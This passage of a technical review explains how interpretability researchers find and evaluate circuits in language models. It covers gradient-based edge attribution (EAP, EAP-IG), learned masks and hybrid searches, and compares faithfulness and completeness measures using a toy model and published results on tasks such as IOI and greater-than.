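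This can happen to B in the invented model. Suppose B sends A a signal that makes A attend to the right word. A writes 0.5 without the signal and 0.75 more for each unit of it, up to 2 units. At that point A's attention is fully on the right word, and a stronger signal leaves its output at 2.0. The signal is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, so corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference by 1.5. But A's output doesn't change when the signal moves slightly from 4, so the gradient is zero and EAP scores the edge at −4 × 0 = 0.

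Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v M(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and m is the number of blends. With m = 1, the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. If B's signal grows in proportion to the clean prompt's share of the blend, the calculation for the edge from B to A is:

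| Share of clean prompt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's signal | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Gradient | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.3, so the score is −4 × 0.3 = −1.2. This is still smaller in magnitude than the true −1.5, but it is enough to put the edge near the top of the ranking. EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with KL divergence as the metric, because the gradient is generally not zero on a blended prompt.

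The difference was large on subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token input to the first MLP block, and its circuits didn't reproduce the behaviour at all until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this. Most of the benefit may come from using gradients at more than one point, since averaging the gradients on just the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of the six tasks.

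### How well the estimates track true patching

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the effects of actually patching each edge. They used a small model on the docstring task, which is to predict the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. A straight-line fit accounted for only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27), and the slope of 0.531 suggests that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. For the edges that the researchers examined closely, the response levelled off as the activation moved from clean to corrupted, so extending the initial slope gave too large an estimate.

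Even so, EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Circuit recovery only requires the important edges to rank above the others, and they largely did. On IOI, only six edges outside the published circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. However, an R² of 0.27 is poor for estimating how much removing an edge will reduce the model's performance.

On GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores had correlations above 0.8 with the true patching effects on all six tasks, and EAP's correlations were always lower. But EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking agreed with the true one better than EAP's did only among roughly the top 50 edges. Over all edges, it agreed less well. A high correlation is therefore compatible with large errors further down the list, where a search that keeps more edges would be choosing them.

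In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that, on a single prompt, the gradient estimates for many components have errors in the same direction. Their method patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for the unmeasured components. If the median error in the sample is −0.05, an unmeasured head with an estimate of 0.30 gets 0.25 instead. The method uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

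For individual MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Zhang and colleagues estimate that within a few thousand prompts, these corrections save as much computation as they require. But they measured one component at a time, and they caution that accurate individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

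Another approach changes the gradient calculation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses RelP, which modifies the rules for passing importance back through the model, and finds that it works well for edges between heads and MLP blocks.

### Learned masks

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge with all the others in place, so they don't test how edges work together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead choose all the edges together by gradient descent. Despite its name, Edge Pruning leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each edge from u to v gets a mask value w between 0 and 1, and the receiver gets a mixture of clean and corrupted activations:

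input to v = Σ [w_uv z_u + (1 − w_uv) z′_u], summed over every earlier component u

Training adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of edges down towards a target. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

The researchers compared the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, removing about 96.6% of the edges with each. A lower KL divergence means the circuit matches the model more closely.

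| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly rose with more data because the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed. ACDC was too slow to run on the larger dataset. EAP did not improve with more data, which suggests that its approximation, rather than a shortage of prompts, caused its weak performance on this task.

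Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges. They found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and False" with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The search took 32 high-end GPUs. The method needs a lot of memory because each receiver gets its own mixture, which requires storing every component's output separately instead of keeping one running sum.

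The training objective rewards a small circuit that works while all other edges carry corrupted values. Edges that matter only under other conditions, such as those on a backup route that takes over when another component is removed, add to the penalty without increasing the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves warn that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

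Older mask methods also need careful tuning and a new training run for every circuit size. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated runs by picking a random size at each training step. One run gives a ranking from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size. Training separate masks for each size took about 50 times as much compute. The method leads a public benchmark for circuit searches, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

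That score averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, and a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Training had maximised the logit difference, which rewards leaving out components such as the negative name movers. Overshooting is an error if the goal is to predict how the real model behaves.

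Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues designed JuntaLearner, a search for components that compensate for one another (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026). It patches whole sets of components and learns which sets do the most damage, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. It can also hold some later components at their clean values so that they can't compensate. In the invented model, removing A alone lowers the score by 0.4. Removing A and C together lowers it by 2.0, and so does removing A while holding C at zero.

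In GPT-2 small, patching the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups. Averaged over runs that held various later heads fixed, the effects were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. On five tasks in models up to Llama-3.1-8B, removing the circuits found by JuntaLearner reduced performance on the target task more than removing those found by EAP-IG or Matryoshka attribution. These experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show whether the method finds MLP blocks that compensate for one another.

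### Hybrid and reinforcement-learning searches

A fast method can also reduce the number of edges a slower one has to search. Syed and colleagues improved their results on the docstring task by running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses EAP with a lenient cutoff and then applies Edge Pruning. On IOI this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone and 4 for EAP alone. The hybrid's circuit matched the model about as closely as Edge Pruning's did.

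When Gu and colleagues used EAP alone to find a small circuit, it dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, while the hybrid kept all four. These heads resemble B, so a strict gradient cutoff can leave out much the same parts as a direct-effects criterion. The test covered only one task in GPT-2 small.

Khadka trained one reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges for twelve behaviours, then applied it to seven new ones. The agent starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest and removes either up to 30 at a time or all the remaining edges out of a component. The table gives the size of the smallest circuit that ACDC and EAP-IG found with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, and the size of the agent's circuit, which also reached 0.9. In the syllogism task, the model must judge whether a statement is true or false, given that its opposite is true.

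| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 edges | 100 edges | 464 edges |
| IOI | 211 edges | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 edges | 2,000 edges | 700 edges |

The agent used about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, fewer than ACDC, but its circuits were larger on nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. Its training took another 600,000 passes, and adapting it to each new behaviour took about 40,000.

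Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the agent's circuits would be missing from a circuit of the same size built from EAP-IG's top-scoring edges. Deleting them made the circuit less faithful on nine of the ten behaviours, so a strict cutoff would have excluded edges the circuit was using. The agent also can't recover edges outside EAP-IG's initial list. For induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, a faithful circuit required about 16,000 candidate edges, and Khadka left the task out.

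### Choices that change what the search admits

All of these methods leave several decisions to the user. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the threshold, metric, patching direction and data can each change the result.

A circuit search can select either nodes or edges. Keeping a node keeps all of its connections, including some that may be unnecessary for the task. An edge search can keep a head's influence on a name mover's query and drop the head's other influences. This describes the computation in more detail but corresponds less closely to pruning, because deleting a head removes all of its edges at once.

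Users also have to decide where to stop. A threshold lets the size of the circuit vary with the task, while a fixed budget sets the size in advance, whatever the resulting accuracy. A common compromise, described in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), is to take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. With a target of 80%, the search can stop before finding the source of the remaining 20%.

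Taking the highest-scoring edges can also produce a disconnected graph. A head may be included without any of its inputs, so it receives only corrupted values and contributes nothing. On subject–verb agreement, nothing remained of EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges after Hanna and colleagues removed such disconnected components. They therefore build outwards from the logits, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. They rank edges by absolute score because choosing the largest positive contributions would improve the circuit's performance but exclude the components that lower it.

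Most automated searches treat an edge as the same at every token position and add up its scores across the prompt. Haklay and colleagues identify two resulting errors. If an edge scores +1.0 at one position and −0.9 at another, its total is only 0.1 and the search may drop it. An edge that scores 0.05 at each of 15 positions has a total of 0.75 and may be included in the circuit, even though it matters little at any one position. On IOI, preventing the first error changed about 17% of the top 1% of edges, compared with about 4% when only the sample of prompts changed. The second error had an effect of similar size.

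Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position and includes edges that carry information between positions. On the greater-than task, its circuits were as faithful as ordinary EAP circuits with far fewer edges. For prompts of different lengths, the method uses a schema that labels stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply these schemas, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

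The corrupted prompts may matter most. Conmy and colleagues found that every method they tested was very sensitive to them. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the exact circuit when it replaced activations with zeros. Seth and colleagues' library includes two methods that need only clean prompts. One learns a mask, and the other tracks how much each component contributes as the model runs.

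EAP and EAP-IG give an edge a score of zero if it carries the same activation on both prompts, because z′_u − z_u is then zero, however much the model relies on that edge. In the greater-than task, the corrupted prompt changes a starting year such as 1741 to 1701, and both prompts should be followed by a two-digit number. Components that only establish that a number comes next will have similar activations on both prompts and score close to zero. Leaving them out of the circuit does little harm when the faithfulness test replaces their activations with corrupted ones, because those still indicate that a number comes next. Deleting the components from the model would remove that information.

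## Measuring whether the circuit is faithful

Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness in much the same way whichever search method produced it. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, each component receives the same kind of mixture as in Edge Pruning, with the mask fixed at 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. An edge in the circuit carries what its sender outputs during the test, not a stored clean output, so a component that receives partly corrupted input passes the effects on. The test is an ordinary clean run if the circuit contains every edge and a corrupted run if it contains none.

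Researchers have several ways to measure how close the circuit's output is to the intact model's, and which of two circuits scores better can depend on the measure they use.

### Four measures of closeness

The simplest measure is the absolute gap, which Niels and Iván give as Wang and colleagues' formal definition of faithfulness:

gap = |F(C) − F(M)|

F(M) is the model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's. The published IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's average of 3.56, which leaves a gap of about 0.46.

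The same gap would be far more serious in a model whose logit difference was only 0.5. To put tasks on a common scale, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a normalised score. It compares the circuit with an empty circuit ∅, in which everything is ablated:

normalised score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means its average logit difference equals the model's. When the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt, F(∅) is the model's result on that prompt, so the choice of prompt affects the scale. Suppose the corrupted prompt flips the answer, with F(M) at 3 and F(∅) at −3. A circuit with no preference between the two answers then scores (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5. If the corrupted prompt favours neither answer, F(∅) is 0 and a circuit with no preference scores 0.

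KL divergence compares the full output distributions, so it also registers changes to words other than the two answers:

KL = Σ p_M(w) ln [p_M(w) / p_C(w)], summed over every word w in the vocabulary

Khadka turns this into a score, 1 − KL / KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with all the edges cut. The fourth measure, answer agreement, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same top answer, including prompts where the model is wrong. Some researchers report several measures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, reports the KL divergence at the final position and how often the right token is among the circuit's top one, five and ten predictions.

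Adding one component to the invented model shows how the measures differ. As before, A writes 2.0 with B and 0.5 without it, and a constant adds 0.5. The new component, D, writes −0.5, much like a negative name mover, and lowers the whole model's logit difference from 2.5 to 2.0. The KL column is calculated as if the two answers were the only words in the vocabulary.

| What is running | Logit difference | Gap | Normalised score | KL divergence | Same answer as the model |
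|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| Circuit {A, B, D} | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| Circuit {A, B} | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Circuit {A} | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.067 | Yes |
| Empty circuit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.168 | Yes |

Answer agreement is the same for all of these circuits on this prompt, because even the constant alone gives the right answer. The other measures distinguish between the circuits, but only the normalised score ranks {A, B} above {A, B, D}.

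### Scores above 1

Scores of 1.33 and 0.67 are equally far from the model's behaviour. The circuit {A, B} makes the right answer about 12 times as probable as the wrong one, while the model makes it about 7 times as probable. Pruning D raises the logit difference from 2.0 to 2.5, but someone who picked the circuit with the highest score would leave out D and have no reason to expect that pruning it changes the model.

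The score becomes harder to read when the model does about as well on the corrupted prompt as on the clean one. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits behind a model's answers to single exam-style questions. They measured performance as the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Three marketing questions put to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave these results:

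| | Model, original question | Model, corrupted question | Circuit | Normalised score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the model slightly favours the wrong options, while the circuit favours the right one. The small difference between the model's two results inflates the score to 2.15. On question 2, the circuit favours the right answer less than the model does but still scores above 1, because the model did better on the corrupted question, which makes the denominator negative.

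The last column is Wu and Barez's alternative:

bounded score = 1 − min(|F(M) − F(C)| / |F(M) − F(∅)|, 1)

This measure penalises overshooting and falling short equally and stays between 0 and 1. In the invented model, {A, B} scores 0.67 and {A, B, D} scores 1. But every circuit whose error is at least as large as the difference between the model and the empty circuit scores 0, so the measure can't rank the worst circuits.

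A score of exactly 1 can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Hanna and colleagues found a fully faithful circuit for a task in which GPT-2 small names the category a word belongs to. They caution that the circuit may have reached that score while missing important heads that work against the right answer.

### How the settings of the test change the score

Miller and colleagues identify six choices behind any faithfulness score:

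- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean values in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices.

Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as connections between heads at particular tokens, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This is more lenient than testing the specified connections, because it keeps every connection between the remaining heads. Their 87% figure comes from this test, with mean ablation at the specified tokens. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

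| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified tokens |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts to get the mean | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than where it comes second |
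| Average the percentages of individual prompts | Higher |

The first result, that the circuit scores higher than the full model, is the most troubling because ablating edges at the specified tokens comes closest to testing the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

The last row concerns whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. That method keeps prompts with a tiny logit difference from dominating the result, but it also hides how much the circuit's performance varies. Although the circuit matches the model on average, Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of per cent on individual prompts, and even the middle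 half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points.

The settings can also change which search method appears to work best. Miller and colleagues re-examined the two tiny compiled transformers on which ACDC had done poorly when it used corrupted activations. At each position, one of them outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to its second attention layer carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit therefore needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

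Conmy and colleagues judged three search methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, although all three searched by resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the full circuit, and some came closer than others. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit required under resampling as the reference, and adapted the two node-based methods to score edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, so the earlier differences between them had come from a mismatch between the search and the reference.

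They recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and testing a circuit defined at specific tokens by ablating at those tokens. They see no replacement value that is correct in general, because the value partly defines the task. For example, an IOI circuit has to include whatever establishes that a name comes next if the test replaces activations with zeros, but not if it replaces them with averages over prompts that all call for a name. An engineer's plan to delete whole heads settles most of these choices, because the matching test sets whole nodes to zero at every position.

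### Scoring a search method across circuit sizes

Most searches rank edges and leave the size of the circuit to the user, so a comparison at a single size can favour one method by accident. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore takes circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plots the normalised score f against the share of edges k. Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve in two ways:

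CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It rewards a method for finding components that help the model get the right answer, even when the circuit overshoots. Matryoshka attribution's benchmark-leading score of 5.6 is a CPR. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. The best value is 0, and overshooting counts against a method as much as falling short. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding parts that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including unwanted behaviour. Predicting the effects of pruning is closer to the second aim. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka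 attribution's published circuits on CMD.

The benchmark's comparison using CMD on IOI shows several effects of the test at once. The test's replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

| Search method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP with corrupted values | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 |
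| EAP-IG with corrupted values | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, corrupted values | 0.38 | 0.33 |

EAP does better when it searches with the same kind of ablation that the test uses, as expected from Miller and colleagues' results. Node circuits do poorly partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact patching does much worse than EAP-IG on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures every edge's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and it tests each edge alone.

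*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong negative components, because including them in its circuits lowers the score. In the invented model, {A} scores 0.33. Adding D lowers the logit difference to 0.5 and the score to 0, even though D belongs in the full circuit. The score recovers only once B is also added.

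Both summaries also give small circuits very little weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that performance at 1–2% of the components counts as much as performance at 50–51%, where nearly every method already does well. Suppose a method's circuits score 0 at every tested size up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% upwards. Its CMD is about 0.07, which looks excellent beside the table above. On GPT-2 small, however, its circuits would still score 0 at 1,600 edges, while ACDC found an IOI circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 using 211. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale. On subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, CPR and CMD both gave a better score to a method whose circuits became good only at larger sizes and then scored above the full model, while the logarithmic version gave a better score to one whose small circuits already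 worked.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits of the same size. They matched sizes because a smaller circuit would naturally preserve less of the model's behaviour. For each circuit they measured two things:

- **Faithfulness:** how close the circuit's output distribution is to the model's on 100 validation prompts, by KL divergence, with resampled, mean or zero values outside the circuit.
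- **Held-out behaviour:** how often the circuit gives the model's answer on 100 other prompts, always with resampled values. On the greater-than task, they instead counted how often the predicted year was later than the starting year.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse held-out behaviour. Ties count toward the total number of pairs but not as misrankings.

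Geng and colleagues first made the circuits themselves, so that any errors in ranking them could not come from a search method. They started from published circuits for four tasks and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. With resampling, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. On greater-than, the rate was 4.4% with resampling, 6.2% with mean ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In those zero-ablation misrankings, the circuit ranked higher did worse on the held-out prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points. On IOI, however, zero ablation misranked fewer pairs than mean ablation did, 19.5% against 24.7%.

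They then compared pairs of circuits that automated searches had found for the same four tasks. Each search ran with 30 random seeds, and both circuits in a pair came from the same method and task. Edge-SP learns a mask over the edges. The table gives the share of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in held-out behaviour in percentage points.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
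|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit as better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Changing the measure hardly helped. Across the four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4%, and the difference in probabilities 17.6%.

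Most of the losses under resampling are small. One percentage point is one of the 100 test prompts, and because the score and the behaviour come from different prompts, some of the reversals between nearly equal circuits are probably chance. Over all three kinds of ablation, though, the three measures all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and the loss was at least five points in 144 of those. These results are a good reason not to choose between two similar circuits on a small difference in faithfulness, but they are weaker evidence that the score fails to separate good circuits from bad ones.

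Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally compute on signals from the rest of the model, but the test replaces those signals. A circuit can therefore score well because it performs well on the replacement signals, whether or not it reproduces what the model normally does.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point and a reversal that held on both sets of prompts. Half of the pairs came from the four language-model tasks and half from small models with known circuits. They restored some of the intact model's signals on edges outside both circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged, and checked whether the score now ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges for each pair and counted a selection only if it also corrected the ranking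 on the held-out prompts.

Restoring replaced signals reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of edges was enough, typically a single component's incoming edges. With fifty attempts, some reversals between close competitors could be luck, but the check on new prompts makes luck an unlikely explanation for 96 successes. The experiment shows that the replaced signals can determine which circuit is preferred. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

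Held-out behaviour is an imperfect standard because it also comes from a test with resampled values, and so measures the circuit in an altered model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this in part, noting that a circuit can match the model's answers in this test without using the model's mechanism. The choice of standard also affects how to read the greater-than result. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling rank the circuits very differently, but the comparison treats resampling as correct from the start. An engineer planning to delete heads might reasonably trust the zero-ablation ranking more.

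### Formal guarantees

All of these tests sample a limited number of prompts and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to its model throughout a continuous range. One of their guarantees covers the inputs, so that small changes to an image cannot separate the circuit from the model. Another covers the replacement values. For each reference input x, it requires

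‖f_C(x | α) − f_M(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in the allowed range

where f_C and f_M are the outputs of the circuit and the model, δ is the tolerance, and α is any set of values that the complement could take on inputs from a chosen region. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network. A verification program then calculates a bound on how far apart the two outputs can get.

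They used this check inside a search that removes one component at a time and keeps a removal only if the guarantee still holds, so every resulting circuit meets the guarantee. When the same search used ordinary zero ablation instead, 38% to 58% of the circuits met it, depending on the dataset. With mean ablation, 33% to 63% did. Circuits found by sampling met the guarantee about inputs in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The certified circuits were similar in size to the others.

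A guarantee can also make the search more dependable. With an ordinary score, adding a component can make a circuit worse, as adding D to {A} does. A search that removes components one at a time can then stop even though two more could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful if the range of replacement values covers the range of inputs, any mixture of allowed values is also allowed, and the circuit meets both guarantees. The search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful.

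So far, Hadad and colleagues have tested the method only on small vision models that classify digits, everyday objects or road signs, or help steer a taxiing aircraft. The circuits had about 5 to 66 neurons or image filters. For the object classifier, certifying against replacement values took about 90 minutes per circuit, compared with a tenth of a second for the ordinary search. Current verification programs can't handle large language models. The guarantee also covers only values that the complement can produce on the chosen inputs, which may not include the zeros left by deleted components.

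Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different kind of guarantee, which they have tested on GPT-2 small as well as on vision models. It concerns whether the search would return the same circuit from slightly different data. They delete examples at random, rerun the search many times, and keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If each example has a probability p of deletion, the decision provably stays the same, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, for any r changes to the dataset, where

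r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For example, r is 5 when τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, so adding, removing or replacing up to five examples cannot change the decision. With EAP-IG as the search method, the certified circuits for IOI and greater-than used up to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

However, stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because a search that makes the same mistake every time will pass. If plain EAP misses the edge from B to A on every example because the gradient there is zero, the procedure would certify that the edge is not part of the circuit.

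## Measuring whether the circuit is complete

Someone who plans to remove parts of a model needs a circuit that matches the model after those parts are removed as well as before. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion tests the match after removal.

### The incompleteness score

Let K be any subset of the circuit C, and let F be the average logit difference. Then

incompleteness score for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

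F(C without K) measures performance when only the circuit's remaining components run, and F(M without K) measures it when the whole model M runs except for K. The circuit is complete if the gap between the two is small for every K, although Wang and colleagues set no cutoff for "small". Each K is a set of components that someone might remove, and F(C without K) predicts how the model would perform without them.

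In the invented model, the circuit {A, B} is perfectly faithful but not complete:

| Removed (K) | Circuit {A, B} without K | Model without K | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Based on the circuit, removing A should reduce performance by 2.0. It reduces it by only 0.4, because the backup C takes over. Removing B has exactly the effect expected from the circuit, so a researcher who tested only B would have no reason to doubt the circuit. Adding C to the circuit brings the score to 0 for every K.

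*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) keeps this definition but allows distance measures other than the gap in logit difference between the circuit and the model.

### Choosing which removals to test

The IOI circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways:

- They drew subsets at random, with every subset equally likely.
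- They removed one whole group of heads at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They ran a greedy search. At each step it picks ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and removes the one that changes the circuit's score most. They ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, including sets from partway through a run.

The random subsets and the groups gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's score of 3.56. (The circuit also recovers 87% of the model's score in the faithfulness test, but that is a separate result.) A gap of 3.09 would occur, for example, if a removal reduced the circuit's score to zero and left the model's at 3.09. Even larger gaps may exist, because each step of the search maximizes the change in the circuit's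 score rather than the gap.

The four greedy sets that Wang and colleagues list contain between four and seven heads. Only about 1.4% of the circuit's subsets are that small, since a random subset contains 13 heads on average. Random sampling therefore provides little evidence about removing just a few heads, where the greedy search found large errors in the circuit's predictions.

Wang and colleagues found these sets hard to interpret because each one mixes heads from several groups. All four include at least one previous token head and at least one induction head. Perhaps the model has ways of detecting the repeated name that the circuit lacks, but nobody has shown this.

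Later researchers have often used weaker versions of the test or avoided it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how the IOI circuit changes under further training, removes only whole groups. The original circuit passed that version of the test but failed the greedy one, so a low score on the whole-group version is weak evidence of completeness. Hanna and colleagues expected a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique, whereas many circuits can reach a given faithfulness. They wanted to prove that the circuits EAP-IG finds are complete, but considered this difficult to test.

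Measurements of how heads interact might narrow the search. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) estimates how much a head's effect depends on what other components are doing. In the IOI circuit, these interactions have similar signs and sizes within each group of heads, which could help researchers pick promising combinations. They also depend on the corrupted prompt. With ABC prompts, induction head 5.5 ranks second of all heads, almost entirely because of its interactions. When the corrupted prompt only swaps one name for another, the interactions nearly vanish, and none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26. The study presents these measurements as a guide to searching over combinations, not a replacement for that search.

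### The full IOI circuit and a narrower one

Wang and colleagues also tested a narrower circuit of 13 heads. It keeps the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the previous token heads, along with two of the four induction heads and two of the three duplicate token heads. It has no backup or negative name movers.

| | Narrow circuit (13 heads) | Full circuit (26 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.1 | 0.46 |
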